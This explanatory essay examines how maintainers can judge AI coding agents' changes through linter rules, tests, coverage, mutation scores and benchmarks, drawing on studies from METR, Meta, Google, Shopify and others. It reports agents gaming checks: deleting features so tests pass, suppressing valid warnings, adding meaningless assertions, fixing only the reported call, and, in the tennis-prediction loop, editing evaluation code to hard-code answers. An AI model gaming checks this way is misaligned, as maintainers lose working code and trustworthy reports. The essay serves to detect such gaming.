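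The rerun exposes suppressions, loosened thresholds and narrowed scope. It doesn't expose deleted features, because deleted code produces no warnings under any rules, so the maintainers need a separate check on what the agent removed. The rerun also misses escape types such as `any`, unless the linter has a rule against them. With ESLint's TypeScript rule `no-explicit-any` on, each `any` that silences a type error adds a linter warning.

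### CodeCureAgent: classify first, then fix or suppress

CodeCureAgent builds the choice between fixing and suppressing into the agent itself. It deals with one warning at a time. A classifying agent reads the rule's documentation and searches the project for relevant code, then answers three questions:

- Does the rule really apply here?
- Might the developer have broken it on purpose?
- Could someone fix the warning without breaking existing behaviour?

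If the classifying agent judges that the warning is real, a repairing agent changes the code. Otherwise the repairing agent adds a suppression, preferably only on the affected line, because suppressing a whole class could hide later warnings. A separate program then builds the project, runs SonarQube again to check that the warning is gone and no new ones have appeared, and runs the tests. If any step fails, the repairing agent gets the error messages and tries again.

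One of the suppressed warnings shows why the search matters. SonarQube flagged a function called `compareNewerIsGreater` for passing its two arguments to `compareNewerIsLower` in the wrong order. The agent recognised that the swap was intentional after looking up where the project used both functions.

Joos and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. Each warning cost about 3 cents and took about four minutes. Their headline result, "plausible fixes" for 96.8% of the warnings, combines 665 code changes with 303 suppressions. With the suppressions ignored, as in the postage example, the warning count falls by at most 66.5%.

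The lower figure understates the agent's success, because many of those suppressions were correct. One of the researchers checked 291 results by hand, one for each SonarQube rule in the data, and judged 86.3% of them correct. The sample included 100 warnings that the agent had dismissed as false. In 19 of those cases the warning was valid, so the agent had hidden a real violation.

The three checks could not have caught those 19, because a suppression comment normally leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The build and the tests still pass, and the warning disappears by design. Of the 304 warnings the agent chose to suppress, 303 passed, so the decision to suppress depends entirely on the classifying agent's judgement. The checks are much more useful for code changes. Without any of them, the system would have accepted 249 faulty patches out of 1,000. A maintainer with limited time should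 therefore read the suppressions before the fixes.

The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from early 2025. In 11 of the 24 wrong classifications, the model contradicted information it had already retrieved, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Another 11 came mostly from badly documented rules, so a better model may still get them wrong.

### Thresholds and messages in one codebase

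In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler (2026) gives the agent more discretion. Böckeler used AI to rebuild an internal analytics dashboard from scratch and gave the agents almost no written guidance on code quality, to see how well they would do with feedback from tools alone.

The most useful linter rules limited the number of arguments a function takes, file length, function length, and cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of separate paths through a function. For example, a function that calculates postage with many nested conditions for countries and weights would have high cyclomatic complexity. ESLint's default settings included none of these limits.

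Böckeler also rewrote some of the linter's messages as instructions to the agent. For warnings about `any`, she instructed the agent to decide whether a proper type was worthwhile and, if not, to suppress the warning and give a reason. For numerical limits, the agent could raise the limit slightly if it considered restructuring unnecessary or impossible. Unlike suppressing the warning, raising the limit slightly allows the linter to catch further decline. If a function scores 12 against a limit of 10 and the agent raises the limit to 12, any score above 12 triggers the warning again.

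The agent often raised the limit for complexity, but not for any other rule, although it suggested good ways to simplify the code when Böckeler pressed it. Böckeler later discovered that only the complexity rule lacked a custom message telling the agent that raising the limit should be an absolute exception. Böckeler takes this as a sign that the wording matters. That is plausible, but the rule was not tested both with and without the message, and complexity may be harder to reduce than length.

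An agent that runs every night could also defeat this arrangement slowly, through small increases to the limit that each come with a reason. After 30 of them, the limit would no longer restrict anything. The second count in the postage example would reveal this because it always uses the original limit.

The length limits had a different side effect. The agent split long files and functions into smaller ones, often usefully. But in the code that draws the web pages, data had to pass through a growing chain of small components, and some components ended up with a great many properties (the values one component passes to the next). Every file satisfied the rules, but the complexity had moved somewhere the rules didn't cover. Recounting warnings under the original rules wouldn't reveal this, because the agent hadn't changed the rules.

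Böckeler was "positively surprised" by how much the linter covered but worried about a false sense of security. Separate AI reviews of the program's overall structure later found problems that the linter's rules couldn't express. The suppressions and raised limits were a good place to start reviewing the agent's work, because the list was short and each entry marked a debatable decision not to fix something.

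### Judging a warning by whether people act on it

All of these measures assume that the rules are worth obeying. Google judged which ones were by watching what developers did. Its Tricorder platform shows the results of analysis tools as comments during code review. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) defines an "effective false positive" as any report that a developer chooses not to act on. A correct warning therefore counts against the tool if everyone ignores it, but a mistaken one doesn't if developers are glad to make the change. Google's book chapter on static analysis gives the example of a warning about a Java method, `contains`, that looks for a value in a table when programmers often mean to look for a key. A programmer who did mean the value can still make the code clearer by writing `containsValue`.

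Each Tricorder comment has buttons. A reviewer can click "Please fix", the author of the change can apply a suggested fix, and either can click "Not useful". For each analyser, Google computes

not-useful rate = NOT USEFUL / (NOT USEFUL + PLEASE FIX + APPLY FIX)

Google puts an analyser on probation when its "Not useful" rate reaches 10% and may switch it off above 25%. By January 2018, a typical day had about 250 "Not useful" clicks, more than 5,000 requests to fix and about 3,000 applied fixes, so "Not useful" clicks made up roughly 3% of the total.

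The formula covers fewer cases than the definition. A warning that a developer ignores without clicking anything is an effective false positive, but the rate doesn't count it. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge this and call clicks a good signal of "developer annoyance", which seems the right description.

The main difficulty with agents is that their fixes are much weaker evidence than a developer's that a warning mattered. Developers are busy, so a warning they fix was probably worth the time. An agent will act on nearly anything. Wynter also gave the models five pull requests with no defects and asked them to review the changes and fix any problems. Without the checker's findings, the mid-sized model edited the code in all 25 runs. The largest edited it in 20 and deleted the feature in the other 5. If Google counted an agent's fixes in its formula, almost every rule would look useful.

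Maintainers' reactions to the agent's changes can replace those clicks if someone records them for each rule. If maintainers reject three of every ten changes that the agent makes to satisfy a rule, the rule's not-useful rate is 30%, which by Google's standard makes it a candidate for switching off. A rule is also probably at fault when an agent has suppressed it 40 times and the maintainers agree with the agent's reasons.

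Google's conditions for admitting a new check also need some revision for agents. One condition was that the problem and its fix should be obvious, and Sadowski and colleagues say that cyclomatic complexity fails it. Böckeler found cyclomatic complexity among the most useful rules for agents, perhaps because an agent can work out a fix that a busy developer wouldn't attempt. The limit on false warnings should probably be stricter for agents, because a developer usually ignores a false warning, while an agent may act on it and delete a field that Lombok needs.

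An incomplete report from a checker can also lead an agent to leave problems it would otherwise fix. One of Wynter's pull requests added a required argument to a function and left four existing calls without it. The checker reported only one of the four. Without the checker, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, repaired the whole defect in all five runs. With the checker's findings, it fixed only the reported call in four of five runs, which left the checker with no errors to report while three calls were still broken.

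## What do passing tests, coverage and mutation scores show?

A passing test suite shows only that the code gave the expected results for the tested inputs, and only for the outputs the tests check. This is still stronger evidence than a clean linter report, because the tests run the code.

Suppose the postage project's only test requires a 1.5 kg parcel to France to cost €12.40. An agent could satisfy it like this:

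```python
def price(weight_kg, country):
    return 1240    # cents
```

The test passes even though nearly every other parcel gets the wrong price. A maintainer would spot this at once, but would more easily miss a function that gives the wrong price only for parcels of exactly 2 kg.

For most code-improvement agents, a change must pass the test suite to be accepted. The suite's value as a check depends on how many bad changes pass and how many good ones fail, and researchers have measured both.

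### Patches that fit only the tests

The program-repair systems of the 2010s accepted many bad changes. GenProg, the best known, searched small edits to a faulty program, favoured versions that passed more tests, and accepted one that passed them all. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, and found that very few were correct (*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, 2015).

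| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that really passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Much of the drop between the first two columns came from badly written test scripts, some of which checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error, not what it printed. The drop to the last column is more relevant here, because it comes from patches that gave the right output on every test input and were still wrong.

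Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. If a feature crashes in one test and no other test uses it, removing the feature makes the whole suite pass. Some of the deletions introduced security vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other systems.

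Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed the bad patches. This time it produced no patches. The better tests rejected the wrong repairs, but GenProg's edits seldom included a right one. Current language models can often write the right repair, so a stronger suite probably helps them more than it helped GenProg. There is still an incentive to delete functionality, though, as Wynter's experiment with removed features showed.

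A test suite that works well for human developers can also be too weak for an automated system. A developer fixing a crash knows what the feature is for and won't normally remove it, so nobody writes a test to check that it's still there.

### What maintainers make of changes that pass

Agents built on language models write far better patches than GenProg did, but their test results still overstate how much of their work is ready to merge. The best evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The agent receives an issue and the code as it stood at the time, and an automated grader then runs tests on the agent's patch.

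METR recruited four active maintainers from three of those projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They either accepted each pull request or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one.

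The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had actually merged. They accepted only 68% of these. An agent whose patches were exactly as good as merged human work would therefore score about 68% with these reviewers, so METR treats 68% as full marks:

adjusted rate = (share of the agent's patches accepted) / (share of human patches accepted)

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted rate is 34 / 68 = 50%. The automated grader's scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass its tests.

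On average, the grader's pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR describes roughly half of the passing pull requests as unfit to merge, but the adjusted averages put the share at a little over 40%.

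The adjustment assumes that the reviewers' rejections of human patches were noise, and that the same noise affected the agents' patches. This is plausible, because the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably over details. But the 68% comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in it. The gap is real, but its size is less certain than that margin implies. With a sample of 47, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points, compared with the estimate of 24.2.

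The maintainers' reasons for rejection fell into three main groups:

- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't resolve the issue, or had bugs.
- **Other code:** the patch broke something elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was too long-winded, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

Patches rejected for either of the first two reasons had faults that the tests missed. Rejections for code quality are different because tests of behaviour can't measure it. The mix of reasons for failure varied between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many patches that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now failed only on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

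METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with 50% success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes by the grader's standard and 8 minutes by the maintainers'. These estimates extrapolate beyond most of the benchmark's tasks, so they are weak evidence for the exact ratio.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The review was somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run CI on the old versions of the code, although METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. They also ignored missing tests, at METR's request, which favoured the agents. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn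 to 43 for pytest, and another project could easily fall outside that range. METR found some sign that the gap was widening over time, but this mostly disappeared when it included only models that were the best available when they were released.

All these pull requests addressed an issue that somebody had reported. Maintainers may also reject a code-improvement agent's proposal because they don't want the change at all. Merge decisions in live projects, where agents can respond to comments, are separate evidence.

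The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and test scores have risen a lot since. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, from June 2026, gives better evidence of what maintainers would accept. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped build its 150 tasks, and a solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would insist on in review. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, found that even the most capable models of the time struggled. A later version also gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In mid-2026, passing tests evidently still didn't mean that code would satisfy maintainers, but FrontierCode doesn't show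 how far the gap METR measured had narrowed.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail a correct change. Suppose the maintainers ask an agent to make the postage function reject negative weights, and a hidden test expects the error message "weight must be positive". An agent that writes "weight cannot be negative" has done what they asked but fails the test.

Flawed tests are common in at least one major benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious, out of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be (34.1%). Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, and some instructions pointed towards the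 wrong behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

The audit also found the opposite fault, tests that checked too little and so could pass an incomplete solution. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. A benchmark's pass rate can therefore be too low for some tasks and too high for others, and the two errors needn't cancel out.

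According to OpenAI, the overly strict tests arise because a developer who adds a feature usually writes tests for that particular version of it and has no reason to allow for other correct versions. People screened SWE-bench Verified to remove such tests, and METR found little sign of them there. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR looked at 31 that had failed the grader, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. Those 31 patches weren't a random sample, however.

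Ordinary projects also have overly strict tests. If a test in the postage project checks that `price` calls the helper `lookup_rate`, it will fail when an agent sensibly merges the two functions. The agent then has to drop a good change or edit the test. Editing the test may be right, but agents can also tamper with tests to make a bad change pass, so a maintainer should read any edited test closely.

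### Running a line is not the same as checking it

When an agent writes tests, a count of passing tests is nearly useless as a measure, because the agent can always add another easy one. The usual replacement is *line coverage*:

line coverage = (lines that run during the tests) / (lines that could run)

Low coverage is informative, because a test can't catch a fault in a line that never runs. High coverage is much less so. Here is a simplified version of the postage function, with prices in cents, and a test for it:

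```python
def price(weight_kg, country):
    total = 900
    if country == "FR":
        total = 1240
    if weight_kg > 2:
        total = total + 500
    return total

def test_price():
    price(3, "FR")
```

The test runs all six lines in the body of `price`, so coverage is 100%. But the test has no *assertion*, a statement that compares a result with an expected value, so it can fail only if the function crashes.

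*Mutation testing* measures whether tests would notice a fault. A tool makes a small deliberate change to the code, called a *mutant*, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it has detected, or "killed", the mutant. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests detect:

mutation score = (mutants detected) / (mutants inserted)

The table lists ten mutants of the postage function and the prices each returns for two parcels. The correct prices are 1740 for 3 kg to France and 900 for 2 kg to Germany.

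| Inserted fault | 3 kg to France | 2 kg to Germany |
|---|---|---|
| `900` becomes `0` | 1740 | 0 |
| `==` becomes `!=` | 1400 | 1240 |
| `"FR"` becomes `"DE"` | 1400 | 1240 |
| `1240` becomes `2140` | 2640 | 900 |
| `>` becomes `<` | 1240 | 900 |
| `>` becomes `>=` | 1740 | 1400 |
| `2` becomes `20` | 1240 | 900 |
| `+` becomes `-` | 740 | 900 |
| `500` becomes `50` | 1290 | 900 |
| `return total` becomes `return 0` | 0 | 0 |

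None of the mutants crashes, so the test above passes on all ten and its mutation score is 0%. Changing its only line to `assert price(3, "FR") == 1740` raises the score to 80%. A second test, `assert price(2, "DE") == 900`, detects the remaining two mutants and brings the score to 100%. Line coverage is 100% throughout, so an agent that accepted only tests that raise coverage would reject both improvements.

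A perfect mutation score shows that the tests would detect these ten changes to the current code, but not that the code is correct. Some mutants are also impossible to detect. Changing `total + 500` to `500 + total` doesn't affect the program's behaviour, so no test can distinguish the two versions. Testers call this an *equivalent mutant*, and a fair score excludes such mutants.

### Two acceptance rules at Meta

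Meta has tried both coverage and mutants as acceptance rules for tests written by language models. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe TestGen-LLM, a tool that adds tests to those that engineers have already written. It keeps a new test only if the test:

- builds
- passes five times in a row
- covers at least one line that no existing test covers

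The tool discards any test that fails, because it can't distinguish a bug in the program from a wrong expected value in the test. The tests it keeps can therefore detect later changes to the program's behaviour, but not existing bugs.

Engineers accepted 73% of the tool's improvements overall. In one trial on the Facebook app, they received 280 proposed tests with no preparation. They accepted 144, rejected 64 and didn't review 61, and the team withdrew the other 11. They therefore accepted 51% of all proposals, or 69% of those they reviewed, so an acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing which proposals it includes.

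In the trials, engineers rejected two tests that, like the worked example, raised coverage but had no assertion. In one of them, the model had left a "TODO" comment where the assertion should have been. Both tests had satisfied all three conditions. Total line counts were also misleading. In the first trial, the tool's 17 tests covered 1,460 extra lines, more than any of the leading engineers managed, but a single test accounted for 1,326 of them and the median was 2.5 lines per test.

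Meta's next tool, ACH, changed the last condition to require that each new test catch an inserted fault that no existing test catches (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025, *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*). ACH starts with a description of a real problem, in this case a past privacy bug. One language-model agent inserts a similar fault into the code, and another checks that the fault changes the program's behaviour. A third writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

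The team applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) and got 571 tests. Of these, 277 (49%) added no line coverage, so the old rule would have rejected them. They typically run lines that existing tests already cover, but with new data, such as the 2 kg parcel to Germany. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), also from Meta, accordingly does not require a test to add coverage.

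Engineers accepted 73% of the ACH tests they reviewed, about the same as for TestGen-LLM, but this does not show that the two rules are equally good. The acceptance rate was 90% among engineers on Messenger and 56% on WhatsApp, and Foster and colleagues suggest that the difference may simply reflect team culture. Reviewers also seemed to favour coverage, since the tests they rejected tended to add none, or to add it only for trivial code. Although the purpose of the exercise was privacy, they judged only 36% of the tests to be possibly or definitely related to it. Acceptance shows that engineers found a test worth keeping, but not whether it will catch a future bug. The inserted faults give at least some evidence on that.

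Equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code, were a manageable problem. A quarter of the mutants that built and passed the existing tests were identical to the original code. In others, the model had added a comment about a bug without creating one. The checking agent alone caught only 47% of equivalent mutants, but stripping out the added comments and discarding identical code raised the combined system's rate to 96%. Engineers never had to look at the remaining equivalent mutants, because they receive a test only after it has detected its mutant.

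### GitHub's test improver moves away from coverage

GitHub's test-writing workflow began with a coverage rule and later relaxed it. In the 2025 version, *Daily Test Coverage Improver*, the agent finds an area with low coverage, writes tests, checks that they pass and measures coverage again. The rule is "If coverage has not improved then exit." Otherwise the agent opens a draft pull request with the coverage figures before and after, and the commands to reproduce them. *On Continuous AI for Test Improvement* (Syme, 2025) reports that trials on three very popular libraries produced several pull requests within an hour.

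An AI agent can raise coverage quickly and cheaply. In one GitHub experiment, an agent wrote more than 1,400 tests in 45 days for about $80, raising a project's coverage from about 5% to nearly 100%. GitHub doesn't report a mutation score or how many bugs the tests have caught, so the result shows that the tests run nearly all the code, but not how well they check it.

The later version, *Daily Test Improver*, tells the agent not to "obsess over coverage numbers" and to look for code with a history of bugs, critical functions such as payments, and untested edge cases. It normally rules out tests for constants and trivial functions. If a new test fails, the agent must investigate and report a possible bug instead of adjusting the test until it passes. This lets the agent find existing bugs, whereas Meta's filters prevent such discoveries. The drawback is that the agent no longer has a numerical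 measure for deciding whether a test is worth proposing.

GitHub publishes no merge figure for this workflow. For a related workflow that suggests improvements to existing test files, it reports that 13 of 19 suggestions led to merged pull requests. GitHub calls this a 100% merge rate, apparently because it leaves out the six suggestions that didn't lead to a merged pull request. Counting all 19, the rate is 68%.

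### What mutation testing costs

Mutation scores are much more informative than coverage, but agents don't always use them, mainly because they take more computing time. Coverage needs one run of the test suite, while a simple mutation tool needs one run per mutant. If the postage project's suite takes 20 seconds and the tool inserts 900 mutants, the full measurement takes five hours. An agent that measured after every attempt would get through very few attempts in a night.

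Tools reduce the computation needed for mutation testing by running only the tests that reach the altered line, or by inserting faults only in recently changed code. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, found that a mutation report on a large project could take more than 10 minutes (Atlassian, 2026). Its developers now usually measure one package, or section of the code, at a time. Their AI assistant reads the report, suggests which class to work on, writes tests and reruns the mutation tool to see whether the score has risen. A developer approves the important steps. Scores rose in all five projects for which Atlassian gives figures, from 56–84% to 80–96%.

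A mutation score is still a proxy, and the assistant tried to raise it in ways the developers didn't want. It wrote redundant tests for the last few mutants, which gave reviewers more to read for little benefit. It also added meaningless assertions such as `obj.equals(obj)` and sometimes tried to change the code under test. Stricter instructions largely stopped the last two problems, but Atlassian is less sure that it has solved the problem of redundant tests.

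In classes with too many responsibilities, the mutation score often stuck at around 60% however good the instructions were. The developers concluded that they had to restructure those classes first. An agent whose only goal was to raise the score might keep adding tests to such a class when splitting it up would be more useful.

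## Does a better benchmark number mean better software?

A better benchmark number shows that the software did one job faster, or with less memory, on one machine. Users benefit only if their use resembles that job and the change didn't make something else worse. If an agent tried a hundred changes to get the number, part of the gain may be luck.

Agents can try to improve many such quantities, including run time, memory use, build time (how long turning source code into a usable program takes) and bundle size (how much code a browser downloads to show a page). Unlike a pass-or-fail test, these numbers can nearly always improve a little further, so the agent doesn't run out of work. Some are much steadier than others. Building the same code twice normally gives the same bundle size, while run time varies with whatever else the machine is doing.

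### Shopify's Liquid run

Liquid, Shopify's template engine, fills the gaps in a page layout with things like product names and prices. It first *parses* the template, working out its structure, and then *renders* the page. In March 2026 Lütke, Shopify's chief executive and Liquid's original author, had a coding agent try to speed up Liquid using a variant of autoresearch. *Shopify/liquid* (Willison, 2026) describes a file of instructions and a script that ran the tests and reported benchmark scores. Within about two days the agent had run around 120 experiments, and the pull request had 93 commits. Changes had to pass Liquid's 974 unit tests, each of which checks a small piece of code.

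The combined time for parsing and rendering fell by 53%, making Liquid about twice as fast on the benchmark. Object allocations, in which a program sets aside memory for new data, fell by 61%. The individual changes were small. One replaced a pattern search with a search for a single byte, which cut parsing time by about 12%. Another prepared the text for the numbers 0 to 999 in advance, which saved 267 allocations per render.

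Shopify's account of the project quotes Lütke's warning when he announced the result: "This is probably somewhat overfit, but there are absolutely amazing ideas in this." Overfit code is tuned to the benchmark's particular examples, so some of its gain disappears on others.

Willison found the gain "truly impressive" for code that hundreds of contributors had worked on over 20 years. But on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a commenter with optimisation experience wrote that "not every 50% speedup is a good idea to pursue", because some fast code is hard to make robust. In a thread that BrokenCogs started there, another commenter thought a performance engineer could find such basic optimisations in a day or two, which may be true, though apparently nobody had done so.

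Other developers' measurements are more informative. In *Another template tokenizer implementation*, jg-rp (2026) reran the part of Lütke's version that cuts a template into pieces. It completed 4,567 runs per second, compared with 2,658 for Liquid 5.12.0. The gain was real but depended on YJIT, a compiler that speeds up Ruby programs while they run. Without YJIT, the new code was no faster than the method Liquid had used in version 5.6.0.

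Shopify had apparently not merged the pull request by early April. NewReleases' *gems liquid 5.12.0* does not list it among the changes in version 5.12.0, released on 18 March. In *Performance*, cpakman (2026) still measured about 60,800 allocations on the `main` branch on 5 April, far above the 24,530 that Lütke's version needed. RubyGems' *liquid 5.13.0* (2026) dates the next release to 29 June but lists no changes, so it is unclear whether Shopify merged the pull request later.

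Shopify has also used the method on other projects, including Polaris, its library of interface components. An engineer first asked an agent to shorten the build in a single attempt, but the result didn't build. The engineer then ran a loop with build time as the measure, starting from 19.1 seconds, and the build became 65% faster. The agent found, for example, that one step processed all 580 component files when only 105 needed it. It also saved time by removing a lot of files, and the engineer discarded such hacks by hand. The 65% figure appears in the account before the clean-up, so the final gain may have been smaller.

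Shopify also reports that, elsewhere in the company, unit tests run 300 times faster and some interface components load 20% faster. These examples come from an internal channel for "wins", so they are poor evidence of how often the method fails.

### How selection turns noise into apparent gains

Suppose an agent tries 120 changes to the postage function and none of them affects its speed. The measured times still vary. Say that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, and that the maintainers know the original run time accurately. On average, the best of 120 such results is about 2.57 standard deviations better than the truth:

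2.57 × 2% ≈ 5.1%

The agent can therefore report a 5% speed-up, quite honestly, from a change that does nothing.

An ordinary significance test doesn't prevent this. A one-sided 5% test accepts a result that luck alone would produce less than 5% of the time, which here means an apparent gain above 3.3%. The expected number of useless changes that pass is

120 × 0.05 = 6

and the chance that none passes is only 0.2%.

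Autoloop's rule that a change must beat the best score so far does little better. In this example, it would keep four or five useless changes. It would also set the record at a 5% gain that came from chance, so a later change with a real gain of 2% would usually fail to beat it.

Repeated runs make the false gains smaller. If the agent averages 16 timings of each change, the noise falls to 2% / √16 = 0.5%, and the best useless change looks only 1.3% faster. But about six useless changes still pass the 5% significance test, because its threshold shrinks along with the noise. Requiring a minimum gain reduces their number, and so does remeasuring the changes that passed.

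| Acceptance rule | Apparent gain of the best useless change | Useless changes accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One run, 5% test | 5.1% | 6 |
| 16 runs, 5% test | 1.3% | 6 |
| 16 runs, gain of at least 2% | 1.3% | 0.004 |
| One run, 5% test, then a fresh run with the same test | 5.1% at first, about 0% when rerun | 0.3 |

The 2% minimum gain also rejects real improvements that are smaller. Liquid's 93 commits together cut the time by 53%, but if they had contributed equally, each would have cut it by only 0.8%. An agent can avoid this problem by measuring small changes as a batch.

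The fresh measurement also gives a fairer estimate of the size of a real gain. A change is more likely to pass when noise happens to favor it, so the first measurement tends to overstate the gain. Maintainers should ask for the second measurement in the pull request and ignore the one used to select the change.

Repetition averages out only errors that differ from run to run. If the machine was busy during all 16 runs of the old version and quiet during all 16 of the new one, the comparison is still wrong. Alternating between the versions helps with that. An O'Reilly article describes a different error, from an overnight autoresearch run of 40 experiments. A linter on the rented machine changed a training setting from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file, so the later experiments measured code that the agent hadn't chosen. Their scores still looked plausible. The developer lost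 about four hours of computing and now plans to check before each experiment that the file hasn't changed.

Counting operations instead of timing them avoids most of the noise. The developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, cut the database and cache operations for one request from 1,487 to 662, according to Tag1's *How we made the biggest performance gains in a decade in Drupal core* (2026). However, a count reflects what visitors experience less accurately than a timing does, because a slow database query counts the same as a quick cache lookup.

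Liquid's overall gain is much too large to have come from selection. Timings in jg-rp's test varied by about 0.1%, and allocations are counted exactly. Some of the 93 commits may still do nothing, since the total doesn't show each one's contribution.

### Fitting the workload

Overfitting to a workload, the set of inputs that a benchmark runs, is a separate fault. Suppose nine out of ten parcels in the postage benchmark go to France, and the agent makes the function check for France before any other country. The benchmark time really falls, but the function gets slightly slower for a shop that ships mainly to Norway. Repeating the benchmark would not reveal this, because every run uses the same mostly French parcels. The cache in tsb, which made repeated sorting of the same data look extremely fast, was a more extreme case of the same fault.

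In Liquid's case, the benchmark gives parsing a lot of weight. gu-log's *Simon Willison's Notes* (2026) breaks the 53% down into a 61% saving on parsing and a 20% saving on rendering. On the `main` branch, cpakman measured 6,426 microseconds for parsing and 1,557 for rendering, so parsing took about 80% of the time. But the introduction to Shopify's *Liquid template engine* explains that the two steps are separate so that a program can do the expensive parsing once and then only render. If a program renders each template *n* times after parsing it, the share of time saved is

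(0.61 × 6,426 + 0.20 × 1,557 × n) / (6,426 + 1,557 × n)

With one render this gives 53%, matching Lütke's figure. With ten renders it gives 32%. With 100 it gives 22%, which is still useful but less than half the advertised gain.

The benchmark was even less representative of Shopify's own storefronts. Shopify (2026) explains that the engine running their templates was already written in Rust, a faster language, while Lütke's agent had optimised the Ruby version. Nearly half of the computing time also went on other parts of each request. By Black Friday, Shopify had replaced the rest of the Ruby renderer with Rust. The March run therefore probably helped other users of Liquid more than it helped Shopify's merchants. Mensfeld's general advice in *Ruby and Rails Performance Roundup* is not to assume that published speed-ups will appear in one's own applications.

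The usual remedy is a held-out workload, which the maintainers use to judge changes and the agent never sees. For Liquid, the agent could work with some shops' templates while the maintainers measured the result on others. This would expose optimizations that help only the templates the agent worked with. But parsing would still get too much weight if the held-out benchmark also rendered each template only once. The held-out workload has to differ from the agent's workload in the same ways that real use does.

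Real traffic is the most direct source of such differences. In October 2026, Bernstein compared two Ruby compilers on live requests to Shopify's storefronts (*ZJIT is now as fast as YJIT*). Over 24 hours, the newer compiler, ZJIT, responded slightly faster than YJIT. But even a full day of live requests is a sample. Bernstein called ZJIT only "probably" as fast as YJIT and wondered whether weekend traffic might exercise code that nobody had optimised.

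### A loop that learned its own test data

Held-out data also stops being held out if a loop consults it after every change. *How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation on 245K tennis matches* (Oak, 2026) describes an example in which agents worked to improve a program that predicts the winners of tennis matches. The program learned from about 245,000 past matches, and a script scored it on 942 later ones, 607 from the men's tour and 335 from the women's. The score, ROC AUC, measures how well the program ranks likely winners above likely losers. A coin flip scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The loop kept a change if the score rose.

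The score started at 0.7454 and reached 0.7609 by the eleventh iteration. The early changes, such as separate settings for the two tours, made sense for tennis. After a few unproductive iterations, the agents began adding specialised models for narrow groups of matches. At iteration 22 they added models for individual tournaments, including Delray Beach, which Oak estimates had perhaps five matches in the test data. Two iterations later the program had 22 specialised models. Each was easy to defend because tournaments differ in climate and playing surface, but together they fitted the program to those 942 matches.

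Oak had barred the agents from editing the data and the tests, but had left the evaluation code in a file they could edit. The agents then added fixed corrections to the program's predictions for particular tournaments and rounds, such as the quarter-finals in Dubai. By iteration 33 there were 122 corrections. In effect, the agents were writing the answers into the program, and the score rose to 0.8523. After Oak repaired the set-up, the score was 0.7449, slightly below where it had started. About 200 further iterations, in cleaner loops, raised it to 0.7611.

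Even the early gain of 0.0155, which Oak calls honest, is uncertain. By a standard formula, a score from so few matches has a standard error of roughly 0.017. Comparing two versions on the same matches is more precise than this suggests, but the loop picked the winning versions by their scores on those matches, so some of the gain could easily be luck.

Oak moved the scoring into a locked file and made the gate reject any change to it. Oak says five lines of code solved "the whole class of problem", but they prevent tampering with the scoring, not overfitting. The specialised models for Delray Beach would have passed a locked evaluator. The item on Oak's list that helps against such models is a separate set of matches for occasional checks. These checks must stay occasional because a loop that receives the result every time will eventually fit the second set too.

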